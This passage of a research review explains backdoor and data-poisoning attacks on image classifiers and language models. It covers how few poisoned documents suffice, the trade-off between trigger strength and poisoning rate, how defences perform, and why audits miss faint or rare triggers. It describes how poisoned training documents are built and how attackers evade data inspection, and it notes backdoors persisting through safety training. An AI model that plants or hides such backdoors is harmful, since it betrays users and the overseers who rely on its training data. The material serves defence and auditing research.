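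They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of shared heads divided by the number in either group. It was between 0.18 and 0.43 across three model sizes and both languages, so three to six of the ten heads were the same. Chance would give less than 0.01. Disabling the shared heads clearly impaired German, but in the two larger models it had no significant effect on French. Lasnier and colleagues suspect that these models produce French almost by default because they trained on so much of it.

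*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. Early layers combine the Latin words into a signal at the last word position. Corrupting that position at any layer stopped the switch to French, so the signal must pass through it. Yet simple classifiers trained to tell French from English by the model's internal state labelled the triggered text as English through most of the middle and late layers. The signal is turned into French words only in the last layer, by a component that also handles ordinary French and accounts for about 63% of the trigger's effect.

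Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal travels in a subspace at a right angle to the model's representation of French. They acknowledge that this representation is poorly defined in layers 16 to 29, so the evidence for a right angle is weak there. The classifiers' failure is better evidence that the model represents the trigger differently from French text.

The two studies are compatible, since the most clearly shared heads in the model of this size are in layers 27 and 30, near the end. The overlap only partly supports the view that a trigger is an ordinary feature, because a model that writes French has to use the components that produce French, whatever prompted it. But the separate signal is not strong evidence against this view, since an honest cue might also have its own representation. A better comparison would be an ordinary English instruction to answer in French. If the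 classifiers also could not detect its signal until the last layer, this late detection would not be peculiar to triggers.

Both studies examined models after training, so they don't show whether the trigger was learned early. Lasnier and colleagues also leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing components in the same way.

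## What does fast trigger learning predict about poisoning attacks?

If networks learn triggers easily, an attacker should need only a few poisoned examples, and even fewer if the trigger is strong. But a trigger that is easy to learn should also be easier for a defender to notice. Of these predictions, experiments best support the one that a few poisoned examples are enough.

### How few poisoned images are enough

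Li and colleagues tested six attacks on CIFAR-10 at several poisoning rates. At 0.5%, or 250 images, four of them succeeded nearly 100% of the time. The other two were presumably the clean-label attacks, SIG and the label-consistent attack, which were much weaker than the rest even at 1%.

The network trains on these images more often than their number suggests, because it sees each one once per epoch. Over 100 epochs, it sees those 250 images 25,000 times in total. The success rates are only weak evidence of early learning, because they come from networks that had finished training.

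### A near-constant number of documents

Language models are a stricter test because they usually train on most of their text only once. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions trained models of four sizes from scratch, each on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a fixed trigger phrase, then random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

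| Model size (parameters) | Training text | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion tokens | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion tokens | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% |

The measure of success was *perplexity*, which is high when text is hard to predict. When the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the output was noticeably garbled. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised it by over 200 at every model size, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed. Halving or doubling the usual amount of training text made little difference to how vulnerable the two smaller models were.

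The failure with 100 documents gives a rough idea of when the backdoor formed. In the runs with 250 documents, a model reached its hundredth poisoned document about 40% of the way through training. If the backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, it can't have started working much earlier than that. By then, the largest model had read about 100 billion tokens and must have learned a lot of ordinary English. So although it needed few examples to learn the trigger, it almost certainly did not learn it before the clean task.

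Another experiment tested whether earlier clean training makes a trigger harder to learn. The researchers took versions of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, saved about 25%, 50% and 99% of the way through its training. They trained each on batches of poisoned text that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. All three versions had a high attack success rate after four batches. But four batches contain about 4,000 poisoned passages, so the test could have missed a small difference. In the fine-tuning experiments with only 20 poisoned examples, earlier clean training did make a difference.

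The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger. It needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which learned to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, they fitted a formula:

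success rate = 0.86 · *n*^(−0.86^*m*)

Here *m* is the number of poisoned examples and *n* is the size of the dataset. According to the formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples when *n* is 1,000 and 34 when *n* is 100,000. Such formulas are only rough guides. The one for GPT-3.5 Turbo gives 32 to 37 examples for the same success rate, well below the 50 to 90 it actually took. Many other formulas would fit about as well, according to the paper.

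Gibberish and a change of language are also simple behaviours. The paper leaves open whether a model needs more examples to learn a complex one.

### Trading examples for trigger strength

An attacker with few poisoned examples could compensate with a stronger trigger. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, calculate how much stronger it has to be in a model simple enough to solve exactly. The clean data form two bell-shaped clouds of points, one for each class. The attacker takes a share π of one class, moves those points a distance α in the trigger direction and gives them the other class's label. The model is a single *quadratic neuron*:

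*f*(*x*) = *w* · *x* + (*q*/2)(*u* · *x*)² + *b*

The sign of *f* is the predicted class. The first term is an ordinary linear classifier, and the second squares one feature of the input, *u* · *x*. Seddik and Seddik compare two models that both minimise the average squared error. The first has fixed features, and they set *q* to zero for it. The second has a feature that has adapted to the data, so *u* is aligned with the trigger.

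With fixed features, training changes the weight in the trigger direction by an amount proportional to πα. A triggered test point lies α further in that direction, so its score shifts in proportion to πα². To keep this shift constant as π falls, α has to grow as π^(−1/2). With a learned feature, *q* is proportional to πα², and squaring the feature contributes another α². The shift is then proportional to πα⁴, so α has to grow only as π^(−1/4).

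For small π, the attack success rate is approximately

Φ( −*S* + *F* · (1 + 2*S*²)/*S* )

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. *S* is half the distance between the class means, and *T* is the length of a trigger with α = 1, both measured relative to the random variation in the data. *F* depends on the type of model:

- With fixed features, *F* = *e*/(*e* + 2), where *e* = πα²*T*².
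- With a learned feature, *F* = *r*/(*r* + 4), where *r* = πα⁴*T*⁴.

Take *S* = 1.5 and *T* = 1, which gives a clean accuracy of 93%. For an attack success rate of 90%, the expression in brackets must equal 1.28, so *F* must be about 0.76. This requires *e* = 6.3 or *r* = 12.6, and solving for α gives the strength needed:

| Poisoned share of the class (π) | Strength needed, fixed features | Strength needed, learned feature |
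|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 25 | 6.0 |
| 0.001 | 79 | 10.6 |
| 0.0001 | 251 | 18.8 |

If the poisoned fraction π is cut to a hundredth, the trigger must be 10 times as strong with fixed features, but only about 3 times as strong when the model has learned the feature. For comparison with the trigger's strength, the class means are 3 units apart. As π approaches zero, the success rate can't exceed about 98.5% in either case, however strong the trigger is.

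Seddik and Seddik assume that *u* is perfectly aligned with the trigger. When they trained *u* as well, its alignment was between 64% and 95% of the maximum. The exponent also depends on the type of model. In Li and Liu's small convolutional network, the time to learn a trigger depends on its frequency times the cube of its strength, which would correspond to an exponent of −1/3. Li and Liu calculate learning time, whereas Seddik and Seddik describe the best-fitting model at the end of training, so the latter's result doesn't show whether a network learns the trigger before the clean task.

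They tested the theory on pairs of classes from MNIST (3 and 8), CIFAR-10 (ship and bird) and Fashion-MNIST, which contains clothing pictures (pullover and coat). The strengths needed followed the predicted exponents closely. But they trained on 10,000 artificial points drawn from Gaussian distributions with the same average and variation as the images, not on the images themselves. The test therefore confirms the calculation but doesn't show that real images follow it.

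In a separate experiment with a neural network, feature learning reduced the trigger strength needed at every poisoning rate. On MNIST with π = 0.01 and α = 1, Seddik and Seddik report that the attack succeeded 97% of the time with feature learning and 15% without. However, clean accuracy was also higher with feature learning (97% versus 85%), although the theory predicts almost no difference, so something besides the learned trigger feature probably contributed to the gap in attack success.

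### Why the number can stay constant

Seddik and Seddik offer their theory as an explanation of the language-model results, but a smaller required share of poison does not explain a constant number of poisoned examples. For a trigger of fixed strength, their formulas require a fixed share of poison, so a dataset 22 times as large needs 22 times as many poisoned examples. If the number of poisoned examples stayed the same, the trigger would have to be 2.2 times as strong even with a learned feature, but the pretraining experiments used the same trigger for every model.

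The clean data may explain the difference. In Seddik and Seddik's model, clean points vary randomly in the trigger direction, so some of them look as if they contain a weak trigger. These points are counterexamples to the backdoor, so more clean data makes it harder to learn. If the trigger is an invented phrase that never occurs in ordinary text, extra clean text contains no counterexamples.

Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, prove a related result. They derive limits on the errors of a poisoned classifier. If the loss is the absolute error and the trigger is long enough, the average loss on triggered inputs is at most

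( *r* + *C* · *h* ) / π

Here π is the poisoned share of the whole training set, *r* is the classifier's average loss on data with the same mix of clean and poisoned examples, and *C* is a constant. *h* is the probability that a clean example lies more than a quarter of the trigger's length from its class mean, measured in the trigger direction. It is smaller when the trigger is longer or points in a direction where clean data vary little. If the clean data don't vary at all in the trigger direction, as in the black corners of MNIST images, *h* is zero and a trigger of any size can work.

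The easiest trigger for an attacker to plant is therefore one in a direction with little variation. Seddik and Seddik write the opposite, but their formula for *T* agrees with Wang and colleagues. Their tests on image statistics used the direction with the most variation, which is the hardest by that formula.

For bell-shaped data, Wang and colleagues find that the squared length of the trigger must grow in proportion to ln *n*, where *n* is the number of examples, even at a fixed poisoning rate. Going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 examples doubles ln *n*, so the trigger has to be 1.4 times as long. Seddik and Seddik's theory doesn't require this growth because they aim for a fixed success rate, such as 90%. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the error on triggered inputs shrinks as fast as a clean model's error on ordinary inputs.

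The paper's limit divides by the poisoning rate π, so it is of little use when that rate is very small. The paper leaves open when an attack can succeed as the rate shrinks towards zero, which is the situation in the language-model experiments.

Learning speed offers a more direct explanation. In the linear speed model, progress on a trigger depends on πα² times the number of training steps. In a single pass over *n* examples, the number of steps is proportional to *n*, so for a given α, progress depends on π*n*, the number of poisoned examples. The number needed to learn the trigger therefore stays constant as *n* grows, if the batch size and learning rate are fixed.

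The linear model also implies that a higher learning rate should reduce the number of poisoned examples needed. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the learning rate 16-fold reduced that number from 90 to 20. This is the predicted direction, but the reduction was 4.5-fold, while the linear model predicts 16-fold.

Limited training may also explain why very faint triggers work less well than Wang and colleagues' theory allows. They put a 2×2 patch in the black corner of 5% of MNIST's training images and trained a ResNet. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, the attack succeeded 72% of the time with a patch value of 1, 91% with a value of 3, and 99% with a value of 30. Clean accuracy also rose with brightness, from 82% to 99%. A network that can't detect the faintest patch treats the poisoned images as ordinary images with wrong labels, which interferes with the clean task. At a high poisoning rate,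 a very faint trigger can therefore lower clean accuracy enough to reveal the attack.

### Are stronger attacks easier to notice?

Wu and colleagues tested one part of Li and colleagues' claim that stronger attacks are easier to detect or disrupt. They ran attacks against 16 defences on CIFAR-10 at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%. Higher poisoning rates usually increased the attack success rate when there was no defence, but with a defence the effect depended on the method.

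Defences that try to separate poisoned from clean examples mostly worked less well at higher poisoning rates, because they missed more poisoned images. These defences include clustering the network's internal responses and Huang and colleagues' decoupled training. When Wu and colleagues instead fine-tuned the finished network on clean data, attacks often worked best at medium rates and less well at 10%.

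Higher poisoning rates also helped a method that removes suspicious neurons. Against SIG, it removed 328 neurons at a rate of 5% and 466 at 10%, and the network stopped grouping the triggered images together only at 10%. In the label-consistent attack, anti-backdoor learning isolated no poisoned images at 5%, while at 10% every image it isolated was poisoned.

More poison can help a defender, but not reliably. Both of these examples are clean-label attacks that probably poisoned the whole target class at 10%, so their results may not apply to dirty-label attacks. In Li and colleagues' tests of anti-backdoor learning, the Blend attack still had a higher success rate after the defence at 10% poison than at 1%. They also report that the defence reduced the label-consistent attack's success rate to 0% at 1% poison, which is hard to reconcile with Wu and colleagues' finding that isolation failed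 completely at 5%.

Wu and colleagues list weak attacks at low poisoning rates as an open problem. Part of the difficulty is that when very little data is poisoned, isolating a fixed share of the training data with the lowest loss captures mostly clean data. If CIFAR-10 contains 50 poisoned images, the 500 images that anti-backdoor learning isolates must include at least 450 clean ones, even if the poisoned images have the lowest losses. For the largest language model in the pretraining experiments, the 1% of tokens with the lowest loss would number 2.6 billion. Even if these included all 420,000 poisoned tokens, only about one in 6,200 would be poisoned.

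Low loss would also be a poor sign of the gibberish attack. No model can predict random tokens, so their loss stays high even after the model has learned to produce gibberish after the trigger. Unusually high loss would be a better sign, but a filter that looked for it would also flag many oddities in ordinary web text. A passage that switches to fluent German might have neither unusually high nor unusually low loss.

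An attacker can also use a faint trigger in the training data and a stronger one after training, so a defender who inspects the training data would see only the faint version. Wu and colleagues found that with the Blend and SIG attacks, networks trained on a trigger above a certain minimum strength responded more reliably to stronger versions of it.

### Auditing training data

A tiny share of poisoned data can be enough for an attack, so an auditor needs to think in numbers of examples rather than percentages. An auditor who checks a random sample and can recognise any poisoned example would have to look at about 2,900 images to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 50 poisoned images in CIFAR-10. For the same chance of finding at least one of 250 poisoned documents, they would have to read about 1.2% of the collection, or 1.2 million documents if it contains 100 million.

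For large collections, checking where the text comes from and limiting how much any one outsider can contribute is probably more practical. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* cites an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. That much text would make up about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical training collection, which is roughly 1,700 times the share that 250 poisoned documents made up in the largest model's training text.

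Seddik and Seddik warn that theories based on fixed features overestimate how strong a trigger must be. In the example above, with π = 0.0001, an auditor who relied on such a theory would look for triggers with a strength of at least 251 and could miss one with a strength of 19.

Training curves are easy to check, and a group of images with the same label and unusually low early loss is worth inspecting. But not finding such a group is not evidence that the data is clean, because the network may learn a weak or rare trigger much later.

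An auditor who can't find the poisoned data may still be able to weaken the backdoor with further training. After GPT-3.5 Turbo had learned to answer in German when the trigger was present, the researchers fine-tuned it on 100 German questions with English answers, and the attack success rate fell below 30%. They had to know what behaviour to train against, but not what the trigger was. The paper also cites experiments by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors persisted through safety training, particularly in larger models.
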